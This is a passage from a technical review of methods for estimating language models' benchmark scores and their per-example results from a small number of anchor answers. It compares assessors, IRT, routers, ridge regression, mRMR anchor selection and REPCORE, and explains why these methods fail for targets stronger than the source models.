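The simplest way to describe an example's text is with an embedding. Pacchiardi and colleagues used one of OpenAI's embedding models and kept the first 1,024 of its 3,072 numbers, because using more hardly improved the assessors. They also tried replacing the embedding with its cosine similarity to the embedding of each of the 100 references. The similarity is close to 1 if the two texts are very alike.

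A third version adds the product of each similarity and the target's result on that reference. Suppose there are two references, one on arithmetic and one on law, and a new question has a similarity of 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second. Suppose also that the log-odds of success are 3 times the sum of the two products, minus 1.5. A target that solved only the arithmetic reference gets log-odds of 3 × 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.9, or a 71% chance of success. A target that solved only the law reference gets 3 × 0.2 − 1.5 = −0.9, or 29%. If the new question's two similarities were swapped, the two estimates would swap as well.

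Logistic regression needs these products because, without them, the target's results shift its log-odds by the same amount on every example, so the same examples are predicted to be hardest for every target, as in the Rasch model. XGBoost, a classifier made of many small decision trees, can learn such combinations without being given the products.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tried the combinations of features, references and classifier on separate validation models and examples, then chose the best one for each test. They chose similarities, with or without the products, in seven of the nine tests and the plain embedding in the other two. They chose XGBoost as the classifier in six.

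### What 100 results from the target can replace

The experiments used two collections of examples on which models' answers were marked right or wrong. HELM-Lite, a reduced version of a broad benchmark, supplied 4,285 examples and the results of 30 models. KindsOfReasoning, which Pacchiardi and colleagues assembled from 22 existing datasets, has 37,529 examples, and they ran 14 OpenAI models on it. They deliberately chose targets that differed from the sources. On HELM-Lite, the eight targets were all from Anthropic and Meta, and the 18 sources were all from other developers. On KindsOfReasoning, the targets were four versions of GPT-4, and the sources were older models up to GPT-3.5.

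They measured AUC separately for each target. In the first test, they split the examples at random. The generic assessor always scored lower than assessors trained on the target's own results, but generally by a small margin. On KindsOfReasoning, those assessors used 26,270 results from the target, and the generic assessor used 100.

That ratio overstates the saving. When Pacchiardi and colleagues cut the training set of the target-specific assessors from 21,016 examples to 3,000, the AUC hardly changed in most tests. An assessor that takes only the text as input evidently gains little from the extra results, so a competing method that uses far fewer is at little disadvantage.

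A random split also makes the task easier than it looks, because it puts examples from every dataset into both the training set and the test set. An assessor can learn to recognise a dataset by its wording and then predict roughly that dataset's success rate for each of its questions, which can be enough to produce a high AUC.

Two ablations separate the contributions of the target and the sources. The first trains an assessor only on the texts of the references and the target's results on them. The second ignores the target and pools all the sources' results as if they came from a single model, so it gives every target the same estimates. On the random splits, the generic assessor, which uses information from both the target and the sources, almost always matched or beat the two ablations.

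Neither ablation shows whether text adds anything to the success rates that an evaluator with a score matrix already has, which is the most important question for filling in the matrix. The source models had answered the test examples, but the experiment had to withhold those answers to imitate new questions. A small experiment in *Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models via Collaborative Filtering* (2025) suggests that text is at least less useful than earlier models' results. On part of the OpenCompass benchmark, predictions worked better with examples represented by those results than by text embeddings.

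#### How many references, and which

Accuracy on the test examples stopped improving at around 100 references, hence the paper's title. But AUC for the validation models peaked at roughly 30, and there was no clear trend on new kinds of task.

The choice of references also mattered little. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared six ways of choosing them, which applied either clustering or factor analysis to the text embeddings, the sources' results or IRT parameters. Randomly drawn references did about as well overall, winning about as often as they lost. But they failed badly in at least one case, when the test consisted of arithmetic and their AUC was below 0.4, which is worse than guessing. With so few source models to learn from, the classifier may be unable to benefit from a better set.

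### New kinds of task

In seven further tests, Pacchiardi and colleagues excluded whole kinds of task from the training data. The last column shows whether at least one of the two ablations beat the full generic assessor.

| Collection | Kind of task in the test | Test examples | Simpler version better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KindsOfReasoning | Arithmetic | 14,943 | No |
| KindsOfReasoning | Causal reasoning | 11,648 | Yes |
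| KindsOfReasoning | Logic, analogy, space and others | 10,938 | Yes |
| KindsOfReasoning | World knowledge, common sense | 8,481 | No |
| HELM-Lite | Mathematics | 1,312 | Yes |
| HELM-Lite | Law | 1,557 | No |
| HELM-Lite | Common sense, medicine, academic subjects | 1,416 | Yes |

AUC generally fell, and no method was consistently best. On some of these tests, even the assessors trained on thousands of the target's own results did poorly. Sometimes they did worse than the version trained only on the references, because the extra data about familiar tasks had made them less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

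Pacchiardi and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline on new tasks. Embeddings may not capture what makes a question hard across different kinds of task, or language models may be inherently unpredictable because their answers are partly random. The first seems more likely, because random answers limit prediction on familiar tasks too, and the researchers had set the temperature to zero. The first explanation also fits the differences between text features. OpenAI's embeddings were generally the best on familiar tasks, but on new ones they often did worse than Word2Vec, a much simpler method that averages a vector for each word.

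How they picked the winning combinations probably contributed too. The validation examples came from the same kinds of task as the training examples, so the procedure favored assessors that had learned the peculiarities of those datasets. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest validating on a different kind of task. *PredictaBoard* (2025), from the same group, helps make such comparisons easier by supplying baseline assessors for 41 language models. Each model has 12 assessors, one for each combination of four kinds of text features and three classifiers, which gives 492 pairs of model and assessor.

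### Active Evaluation Acquisition

When source models have answered the examples, a method can learn from both their answers and the examples' text. In *Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) do this with a neural process, a network that takes any set of examples with known results and estimates the results on all the others.

The network joins the embedding of each answered example to the target's result on it. It condenses these pairs into a short list of numbers that describes the target, much as abilities do in IRT. For each unanswered example, it gives more weight to the answered examples it has learned to treat as relevant, and estimates the target's result. To train the network, Li, Ma and colleagues repeatedly take a source model, give the network a random part of that model's results, and have it estimate another part.

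A second network picks the examples that the target should answer, one at a time. It learns by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a reward. After each pick, the reward is the fall in the average squared error on the examples that are still unanswered:

reward = (mean squared error before the pick) − (mean squared error after it)

The error can be computed during training because all the true results are known. Simpler rules did worse. One, which always picked the example with the most uncertain result, failed to explore the benchmark.

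The reward measures errors on single examples. The published evaluation does not: Li, Ma and colleagues average the estimates for each target and report only how far the estimated full-benchmark score is from the true one. For MMLU they trained on 1,000 models and tested on more recently evaluated ones. These are the mean absolute errors with 100 answers from the target, in percentage points:

| Examples the target answers | Plain average | IRT | Neural process |
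|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2 | – | 1.8 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* anchors | – | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Learned picks | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

Most of the gain comes from the predictor. With random examples, the neural process cuts the error from 4.2 points to 1.8, and using the learned picks instead cuts it by another half point. Without a predictor, the learned picks do worse than random ones, because they aren't trained to be representative of the benchmark.

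It is harder to tell how much the meaning of the text contributes. Replacing the best embedding model with either of two weaker ones raised the error on MMLU from 1.3 points to between 2.2 and 2.3. But the sources had answered every example, so the network might use an embedding mainly to identify a question whose difficulty it has already learned, and a more detailed embedding identifies the question better. Choosing examples by clustering their embeddings was no better than choosing them at random, much as Vivek and colleagues had found for rankings.

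A more direct test of the text removed the sources' results on 15 of MMLU's 57 subjects. The network could add its own confident estimates for those subjects to its training data, and the target could still answer questions from them. The learned picks again gave the lowest error, but the estimated scores were less accurate than with complete records. This error covers all 57 subjects, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimates were on the 15 removed ones or on single questions.

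### Rating what an example demands

Embeddings mix an example's topic, style and format with whatever makes it difficult. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead has a language model rate each example on 18 demands. A random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, then predicts one language model's success on each example from these ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The paper compares this classifier with one that uses averaged word embeddings and with a language model fine-tuned on the examples' full text.

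*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) adapts the ratings to a target that has answered only a few examples. GPT-4o rates each example from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences. K-means groups examples with similar ratings, and the target answers one from each group. The method then fits a logistic regression for each demand, relating the target's success to that demand alone. It adds artificial failures at a demand level of 20 so that the predicted chance of success falls as the demand rises. The estimate for each remaining example is the average of the 16 predictions.

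This method needs no source models, so it works on an entirely new benchmark. But the plain average gives all 16 demands equal weight, even when one decides the outcome and the others are irrelevant. For example, if a question requires specialist knowledge that the target lacks, the regression for that demand might predict a 10% chance of success while the other 15 predict 60%. The estimate would still be 57%. Examples with identical ratings also get identical estimates, and only 52.3% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, have a unique set of ratings.

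Bean and colleagues don't score the estimates for single examples. They combine them with the weighted average of the answered examples and report errors in the full-benchmark score. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks with 28,659 examples in total, the mean absolute errors for 95 recent target models were, in percentage points:

| Examples answered | Random | gp-IRT | Scales++ |
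|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 143 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 287 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 573 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The advantage over random examples is clearest with the smallest set and disappears at 573 examples. On Humanity's Last Exam, for six target models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the error was 3.5 points with a selected 1% of the questions and 5.3 with a random 1%. With 2% of the questions, the errors were 2.9 and 3.2, a difference within the noise.

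Rating each example takes 16 calls to GPT-4o, whereas the IRT baseline needs the results of 300 source models. A cheaper version predicts the ratings with a small network trained on 8,000 rated examples, and it rated the whole leaderboard in under 20 minutes. Bean and colleagues still regard methods based on source results as strong candidates for anyone who already has those results.

### Difficulty from text, ability from answers

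The assessors have to learn difficulty and ability together. IRT can estimate them separately, using the text of a new example for its difficulty and the target's answers to the anchors for its ability. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) trains a model to predict a question's difficulty from its content and tests the approach on 22 benchmarks and 183 language models.

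Ge and colleagues extend this to coding tasks. They fit an ordinary Rasch model to the records of earlier agents, then fix the difficulties and fit a linear formula that predicts them from the task's description, its tests, a correct solution and the state of the code. Some features are embeddings, and others are a language model's ratings. On new tasks, every set of features they tried beat a baseline that uses only each agent's average success rate, but that baseline, like those in *Beyond Scores*, doesn't distinguish between new tasks. The method also excludes agents whose language model is missing from the training records, so a new target would first have to answer some anchors.

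*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) gathers agents' results from 17 benchmarks and predicts difficulty from descriptions of the task, its environment and the available actions. The records average only 1.2 attempts per pair of agent and task, so random variation affects the difficulties it learns from. It also predicts a single difficulty per task, so even accurate predictions again put the tasks in the same order for every target.

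Other predictors avoid this problem by using more information about the target, but some of it is unavailable for a new model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains a language model to judge whether a named model will answer a question correctly. In one version, the only inputs are the question and the model's name, which is little help if that model was absent from the training data. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025) predict success from the target's internal activations after it has read the question. This method can't be used on a closed model because its activations aren't accessible.

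### Model routers

The closest successors to the generic assessor come from model routing, where software sends each question to one of several language models to balance quality against cost. A router has to estimate how well each model would do on a question that none of them has answered, and developers want to add new models without retraining the router. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) describes each new model by its performance on a small set of prompts, as Pacchiardi and colleagues do with their reference results.

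Two other routers build on IRT. *IRT-Router* (2025) moves the embedding of a new question towards the average of its nearest neighbours in the training data, which should help if the question has unusual wording. *Breaking Model Lock-in* (2026) predicts several difficulties and discriminations for each question from its text, so different questions can be hard for different models. *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (September 2026) trains a single router for many tasks and sets of models. The router takes a record of each available model's behaviour as input.

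However, good routing is weak evidence of good per-example estimates. If a cheap and an expensive model both solve the same 70 of 100 questions and both fail on another 20, the router's choice affects answer quality on only the remaining 10. A router can also choose correctly with badly wrong probabilities. If the models' true chances of success on a question are 90% and 80%, estimates of 50% and 40% lead to the same choice. To show that a router could fill in a target's missing results, its developers would have to compare its estimates for single questions with the target's actual results.

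## Random anchors and regression, 2025 to 2026

Much of the work on Anchor Points and *tinyBenchmarks* went into choosing which examples the target answers. That effort may be unnecessary. One early sign was that the generic assessor did about as well with random references as with carefully chosen ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks and concluded that the choice of anchors plays a minor role. They argue that it matters more to learn how results on the anchors relate to the full-benchmark score. In May 2026, Bowyer and colleagues replied that choosing better anchors does reduce the error, provided the regression is also good. Both studies measured errors in the full-benchmark score, not on single examples.

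### Fifty random examples

The 19 benchmarks are five of the GLUE tasks from the Anchor Points study, six benchmarks from HELM-Lite, seven from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and ImageNet, a test of image classifiers with 50,000 photographs. Each has results from 83 to 448 models. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt randomly assigned three-quarters of the models as sources and the rest as targets, had each target answer 50 examples, and repeated this 100 times. Because the split is random, the targets resemble the sources, so this tests interpolation.

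The baseline is the random-sample mean. If a target's true score is p, the standard error of its mean result on n random examples is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 70% and 50 examples, the standard error is √(0.21 / 50), or 6.5 points. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 times the standard error, so the mean is typically off by 5.2 points. For a score of 90%, it is typically off by 3.4 points. The measured average over all targets and benchmarks was 4.8 points, which fits the formula.

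The strongest simple competitor keeps the random examples and replaces the plain mean with ridge regression. Each source model is one data point. Its results on the 50 anchors form the input x, and its full-benchmark score is the output y. The regression finds the constant w₀ and the weights w, one per anchor, that minimise

Σ (y − w₀ − w · x)² + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the source models. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. On HELM-Lite, the regression has to find 51 numbers from about 62 sources, so an unpenalised fit would mostly follow accidents in the data.

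Regression helps correct for a random sample that happens to be easier than the rest of the benchmark. On such a sample, the plain mean overestimates the target's score, and the target's answers alone don't reveal the error. But the source models also score higher on those examples. If they score 6 points higher there than on the full benchmark, the regression learns to subtract about 6 points. It also learns to give more weight to anchors that strong models solve and weak models fail.

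These are the mean absolute errors of the full-benchmark score, in percentage points, averaged over the 19 benchmarks:

| Method | 50 anchors | 100 anchors | 200 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples, plain mean | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Random anchors, ridge regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
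| Anchor Points, weighted score | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Anchor Points, predictor | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

With 50 random anchors, ridge regression had an average of 37% less error than the plain mean. gp-IRT, which picks its anchors by clustering, had 30% less, and the weighted score of Anchor Points was no better than the plain mean. The regression is also faster to fit, taking 0.02 seconds on ImageNet compared with 29 minutes for gp-IRT.

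In Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's results, regression on 50 random anchors has an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for the plain mean of 100 examples. With 100 anchors and 200 examples, the two methods are level. These averages don't support their further claim that the plain mean beats every other method if it gets twice as many examples.

The case against careful selection is also weaker than the 50-anchor column suggests. With 100 anchors, the IRT methods match regression on random anchors, and with 200, p-IRT has the lowest error in the table. Most rows differ in both the anchors and the predictor, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. The row for the best of 10,000 random sets isolates the effect of the anchors, because it uses the same ridge regression and picks the set by cross-validation. The reduction rises only slightly, from 37% to 42%. But there are more than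 10⁸⁴ ways to choose 50 examples from 1,000, so 10,000 random tries are unlikely to include an exceptionally good set.

### Anchors that are informative and not redundant

Bowyer and colleagues treat the anchors as the inputs of a regression and borrow a standard method for choosing inputs, called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR). It depends on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For two examples with right-or-wrong results, it is

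I(X₁, X₂) = Σ p(x₁, x₂) · ln[ p(x₁, x₂) / (p(x₁) · p(x₂)) ]

The sum runs over the four combinations of right and wrong, and each p is a share of the source models. Suppose half the source models solve each of two examples. The mutual information is 0 if success on one example is unrelated to success on the other, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if the same models solve both.

An example's relevance is its mutual information with the sources' full-benchmark scores, Y. The algorithm starts with the most relevant example. It then keeps adding the example X with the highest value of

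I(X, Y) / [average of I(X, A) over the anchors A chosen so far]

Suppose the first anchor is a question about fractions. A second fractions question has a relevance of 0.28 and a redundancy of 0.40 with the anchor, while a geometry question has a relevance of 0.20 and a redundancy of 0.05. Dividing relevance by redundancy gives 0.7 for the fractions question and 4 for the geometry question, so the geometry question becomes the next anchor even though it is less relevant. Subtracting redundancy from relevance, or ignoring redundancy, gave worse estimates.

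Bowyer and colleagues then replace ridge regression with kernel ridge regression. The estimated score of a target with anchor results x is

f(x) = Σ αₘ · (xₘ · x + 1)²

where m runs over the source models and xₘ holds source m's anchor results. If right is 1 and wrong is 0, then xₘ · x is the number of anchors that both models solved. The squared expression, called the kernel, is 9 for two shared successes and 25 for four. The weights are

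α = (K + λI)⁻¹ y

where K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of sources, I is the identity matrix, and y holds the sources' full-benchmark scores.

Squaring adds the products of pairs of anchor results, and each product is 1 only if the model solved both anchors. The regression can therefore give solving two particular anchors together more or less weight than the sum of their separate weights. Fifty anchors form 1,225 pairs, but the fit still needs only one α per source. Higher powers, which add products of three or four results, gave larger errors, probably because they overfit.

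### How much the choice of anchors adds

For right-or-wrong benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues used the HELM-Lite and Open LLM Leaderboard records prepared by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt. They tried 15, 30 and 50 sources, drawn to cover the whole range of scores, and anchor sets of 5%, 10% and 15% of each benchmark. The table shows the results on the seven leaderboard benchmarks with 30 sources and 10% of the examples, which is about 54 anchors on the smallest benchmark and 1,200 on the largest. Errors are in percentage points of the full-benchmark score. The last column is calculated from Kendall's rank correlation and ignores ties.

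| Anchors | Predictor | MAE | Model pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain mean | 2.80 | 88% |
| Anchor Points | Weighted average | 3.77 | 87% |
| Clustered IRT parameters | gp-IRT | 1.85 | 90% |
| Best of 10,000 random sets | Ridge | 1.93 | 89% |
| Best of 10,000 random sets | Kernel ridge | 1.86 | 90% |
| mRMR | Ridge | 1.79 | 91% |
| mRMR | Kernel ridge | 1.54 | 92% |

mRMR anchors have an error 17% lower than the best of 10,000 random sets when the predictor is kernel ridge regression, but only 7% lower when it is plain ridge regression. The kernel also helps much more with mRMR anchors than with the random sets, so the two improvements depend on each other.

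In another comparison, the targets were ranked without regression, by their plain average on the anchors. With the mRMR anchors, this gave a Kendall correlation of 0.825, about the same as kernel ridge regression on those anchors (0.822). With anchors from the random search, it gave only 0.760. This is good evidence that the choice of anchors matters for rankings, because the plain average involves no predictor that could explain the difference.

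The two studies therefore disagree less than you would expect from their titles. In both, most of the improvement over the plain mean doesn't require a sophisticated choice of anchors, and mRMR adds a smaller gain. Both studies also found that neither gain is reliable when the targets are stronger than the sources.

#### Representative or medium-difficulty anchors

Clustering produces anchors that represent the benchmark, including its very easy and very hard examples. mRMR mostly picks examples of medium difficulty, partly because an example's mutual information with anything else can't exceed the uncertainty in its own result. This limit is 0.69 nats if half the sources solve the example, 0.33 if 90% do, and 0.06 if 99% do. An example that nearly every source solves may represent a large part of the benchmark, but it hardly helps to tell one model from another.

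Medium-difficulty anchors are a poor choice when there are too few sources. With 15 sources, mRMR could not reliably find the informative examples, and gp-IRT had lower errors but worse rankings. The way Bowyer and colleagues estimate relevance probably contributes to mRMR's difficulty. Their estimator compares each source with its five nearest neighbours among the sources that got the same result on the example, and it returns zero if there aren't five. An example can therefore get a nonzero relevance only if at least six sources solved it and at least six failed it. With 15 sources, that means six to nine must have solved it. The range is 6 to 24 with 30 sources and 6 to 44 with 50.

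Bowyer and colleagues fixed the number of anchors at 50, 100 or 250 and found that the advantage of kernel ridge regression over gp-IRT and Anchor Points shrank as the ratio of sources to anchors fell. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt had far more sources, up to 336 on the leaderboard benchmarks.

mRMR is also not the best choice for every kind of score. On document summaries with graded scores, it did not consistently beat the random search. On programming tasks, Bowyer and colleagues chose anchors using success on a single attempt, then estimated the share of tasks a model solves at least once in up to 64 attempts. Examples chosen by Anchor Points, combined with ridge regression, clearly did best when the anchors made up 10% or 15% of the benchmark. More attempts change which tasks have medium difficulty. For example, a task with a 30% chance of success on one attempt has a 94% chance of at least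 one success in eight (1 − 0.7⁸), so it becomes easy.

### How many examples separate two close models

Even with well-chosen anchors, a handful of examples can't reliably rank closely matched models. Suppose only the stronger of two models is right on 11% of the examples and only the weaker is right on 9%, so their results differ on 20% of the examples and their true scores differ by 2 points. On n random examples, the standard error of the measured gap is about √(0.2 / n). With 50 examples that is 6.3 points, about three times the true gap, and the stronger model comes out ahead only about 62% of the time, leaving ties aside. Raising that to 80% takes about 350 examples, and 95% takes about 1,350.

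These numbers fit Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta's finding that it takes several hundred examples to separate close models. The number needed also depends on how often the two models' results differ. If they differ on only 6% of examples, as might happen with two versions of one model, about 105 examples are enough for 80%.

### SparseEval

SparseEval, which Zhang, Guo and colleagues published in February 2026, predicts with a small neural network and uses the network's errors to guide its choice of anchors. It starts with either clustered or random anchors, whichever do better on a few validation models. Random anchors sometimes did better on MMLU, where examples form weaker clusters.

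The network then learns to predict the sources' full-benchmark scores, and its errors decide which anchor to replace. For each example that is not yet an anchor, SparseEval calculates

|Σ sₘ · eₘ|

where sₘ is 1 if source m solved the example and −1 if it did not, and eₘ is the amount by which the network overestimates that source's score. Suppose the errors for four sources are 2, 1, −1 and −2 points. An example that only the first two solved gets 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6. One that only the first and third solved gets 2 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. The first example tracks the network's mistakes more closely, so it is the better addition. It replaces the anchor whose results have the least influence on the error, and the cycle repeats with a newly trained network.

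On MMLU, the mean absolute error of the full-benchmark score was 1.7 points with 20 anchors and 0.8 with 100, compared with 5.9 and 2.2 for gp-IRT. On GSM8K it was 3.3 and 1.6, compared with 5.3 and 2.4. These are large improvements, but the main comparison includes only Anchor Points, gp-IRT and TailoredBench. It therefore doesn't show whether the network and the repeated swaps improve accuracy enough to justify using them over ridge regression on random anchors, which takes little compute.

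### Fitting the same regression to every example

A regression that predicts the full-benchmark score directly from the anchors doesn't estimate results on individual examples. The Anchor Points predictor does, but Bowyer and colleagues dropped it on the grounds that its estimates of the full-benchmark score are less accurate than the weighted average. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that the predictor had a higher error than the weighted average with 200 anchors, but a lower error with 50 or 100.

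The predictor's poor result with 200 anchors may also have little to do with its estimates for single examples. In the formula that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt give for it, the estimated score is the average over the unanswered examples only. RTE has 277 examples, so with 200 anchors the score would be an average over the other 77, and the target's known results on 72% of the benchmark would not directly count toward it.

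Ridge regression can also estimate results on single examples. Its fitted weights are a linear function of the outputs y, so an evaluator can replace the column of full-benchmark scores with the whole score matrix and get a prediction for every example. If λ is the same throughout, the average of these predictions exactly equals the prediction for the average. The same is true of kernel ridge regression, since α is also linear in y.

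Here is an invented case with one anchor, three other examples and λ = 1. Sources A and B solved the anchor, and C and D did not.

| | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Source C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Source D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate if the target solves the anchor | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Estimate if the target fails the anchor | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

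For a target that solves the anchor, a regression on the average column alone gives 0.67, which is also the average of the per-example estimates, 0.875, 0.375 and 0.75. The per-example estimates also show that the target is most likely to fail example 2, and that the estimate for example 3 depends most on whether the target solved the anchor.

This needs no further answers from the target or runs of the sources, but it does need a different penalty. A full-benchmark score averages hundreds or thousands of results, so it contains much less noise than a single result. A λ that suits the average will usually be too small for single examples, and the regression will fit noise in the sources' results. An evaluator could choose a larger λ by leaving out one source at a time and predicting its results. The average of the per-example estimates might then be a slightly less accurate estimate of the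 full-benchmark score.

The anchors may also have to change. mRMR selects examples that are relevant to the total score, and these may not help predict the result on a question where success is unrelated to the total. One could instead measure an example's relevance by its average mutual information with all the other examples. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, this requires calculating mutual information for about 72 million pairs.

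A regression can also work along the rows of the score matrix. Each anchor is then a data point, with the sources' results on it as the inputs and the target's result as the output. If the fit finds, for example, that the target's results are close to 0.6 times source A's plus 0.4 times source C's, the same weights give an estimate for every example that the sources have answered. This is a more flexible form of copying the nearest source. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt use such a regression inside a method called augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). They use its per-example predictions only to estimate the full-benchmark score, and don't report how accurate those predictions are.

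### REPCORE, and a test on single examples

*Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement between predicted and actual results on single examples, using only 10 to 50 answers from each target model. Its method, REPCORE, is for benchmarks that only about ten source models have answered. With ten source models, a question can have only 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong answers, so clustering by these patterns can't separate thousands of MMLU-Pro questions from one another.

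REPCORE therefore chooses anchors using the source models' hidden states. A hidden state here is the list of numbers in a model's last layer when it produces the final token of its answer. These lists differ in length and meaning between models, so a neural network learns to convert each one into a common form with 32 numbers, from which it can predict whether the answer was right. For each example, REPCORE averages these numbers over the sources. It then clusters the examples by their averages and takes the example nearest each cluster's centre as an anchor. The sources must be open models, but the target can be closed because the method uses only the target's answers.

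With 30 anchors and the same predictor, choosing the anchors by clustering hidden states gave a full-benchmark error of 4.9 points, averaged over five benchmarks. Choosing them by clustering right-or-wrong marks gave 5.5, so the choice of anchors mattered slightly. A plain mean of 30 random examples had an error of about 6.2 points. With 200 examples, the plain mean's error fell to 2.3 points, close to REPCORE's 2.1.

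The per-example test covered 90 to 101 models per benchmark, with ten chosen at random as sources and the rest used as targets. The table shows agreement on single examples when either 10 or 50 of the target's answers are used. The Anchor Points column gives results for a version of that method that clusters right-or-wrong marks.

| Benchmark | Anchor Points, 10 / 50 | gp-IRT, 10 / 50 | REPCORE, 10 / 50 |
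|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 76% / 73% | 81% / 84% | 85% / 87% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 61% / 63% | 62% / 69% | 70% / 73% |
| GSM8K | 77% / 75% | 82% / 86% | 86% / 89% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60% / 63% | 61% / 73% | 73% / 76% |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus (images with text) | 65% / 67% | 59% / 75% | 77% / 80% |

These results also show how errors on individual examples can cancel out in the full-benchmark score. On BIG-Bench Hard with 20 anchors, gp-IRT and REPCORE had nearly the same error in that score, 6.8 and 6.9 points, but gp-IRT agreed with the target on 63% of individual examples, compared with 71% for REPCORE.

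REPCORE's lead does not show that it can identify which examples a particular target fails. Its predictor is a ridge regression along the rows with one input, the share of sources that solved the example. The estimate for every example is a + b · (share of sources), and the target's answers on the anchors determine only a and b. If a is −0.1 and b is 1.1, an example that six of the ten sources solved gets 0.56, which counts as right, and one that five solved gets 0.45, which counts as wrong. The cutoff may differ for another target, but the examples stay in the same order as long as b is positive, as in the Rasch model. With ten sources there are 11 possible shares, so the right-or-wrong estimates can form only 12 different patterns, however many targets an evaluator tests.

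The natural baseline is to predict that the target solves an example if most of the sources solved it, without using any of the target's answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report neither this baseline nor the agreement from always predicting the target's more common result, so readers can't tell how much the 10 to 50 answers contributed. They also tried giving the regression each source's result as a separate input, which would allow different examples to be hard for different targets. With ten sources, this made the rankings worse and left the error in the full-benchmark score about the same, but they give no agreement figures.

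## Stronger and unfamiliar models, 2025 to 2026

Developers mostly want to evaluate new models, which tend to be stronger than those already on record. Tests that split existing models at random are weak evidence about this case, because their source models include models of every strength. When Zhang, Dorner and Hardt used only weaker models as sources, most methods did worse than the random-sample mean, and Bowyer and colleagues found the same in 2026. Both studies measured errors in the estimated full-benchmark score, but much of the problem comes from individual examples that no source model has solved.

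### Sources weaker than the targets

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt tested ridge regression on random anchors on ImageNet, using only image classifiers with less than 80% accuracy as sources. The regression still beat the random-sample mean for targets within that range, but its estimates became much worse for targets above 80%. When the sources covered the whole range of accuracy, the regression's error was less than half that of the random-sample mean.

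They then tested all 19 benchmarks, using the lowest-scoring half of the models as sources and the top 30% as targets. The table shows the mean absolute error of the full-benchmark score in percentage points. The first column of numbers gives the random-split results for comparison.

| Method | Similar targets, 50 anchors | Stronger targets, 50 | Stronger targets, 100 | Stronger targets, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
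| Random examples, plain mean | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Anchor Points, weighted score | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, ridge | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| Random anchors, ridge | 2.9 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points, predictor | 3.6 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| Low-rank completion (PCA) | 3.7 | 14.9 | 12.2 | 9.3 |

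The best method for similar targets, ridge regression on the best of 10,000 random anchor sets, was less accurate than the plain mean on every benchmark. More anchors hardly help the regressions. Going from 50 to 200 anchors cuts the plain mean's error by more than half, but ridge regression on random anchors still has an error of 11.1 points at 200. Sampling noise shrinks as anchors are added, so most of the remaining error must be a bias learned from the sources.

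This split is harsh, because it leaves out the models between the two groups. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried sources from the bottom 70%, which leaves no such gap. They used 30 sources, seven leaderboard benchmarks and anchor sets of 10%, and again took the top 30% as targets. These are the errors in percentage points:

| Method | Similar targets | Sources from bottom 70% | Sources from bottom 50% |
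|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR anchors, kernel ridge | 1.5 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 3.8 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| gp-IRT | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Random examples, plain mean | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| AIPW | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Even without the gap, their best method's error grew fivefold. With sources from the bottom half, kernel ridge regression also ranked models less accurately. It put 76% of model pairs in the right order, down from 92%, while the plain mean stayed at 88%.

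### Examples that no source has solved

If every source failed an example, that example's column in the score matrix contains only zeros. Because the column doesn't vary, its correlation with any anchor is undefined and their mutual information is zero. A least-squares line fitted to it has a slope and an intercept of 0, so it predicts that the target will fail the example, whatever the target did on the anchor. Ridge regression and copying the nearest source give the same prediction.

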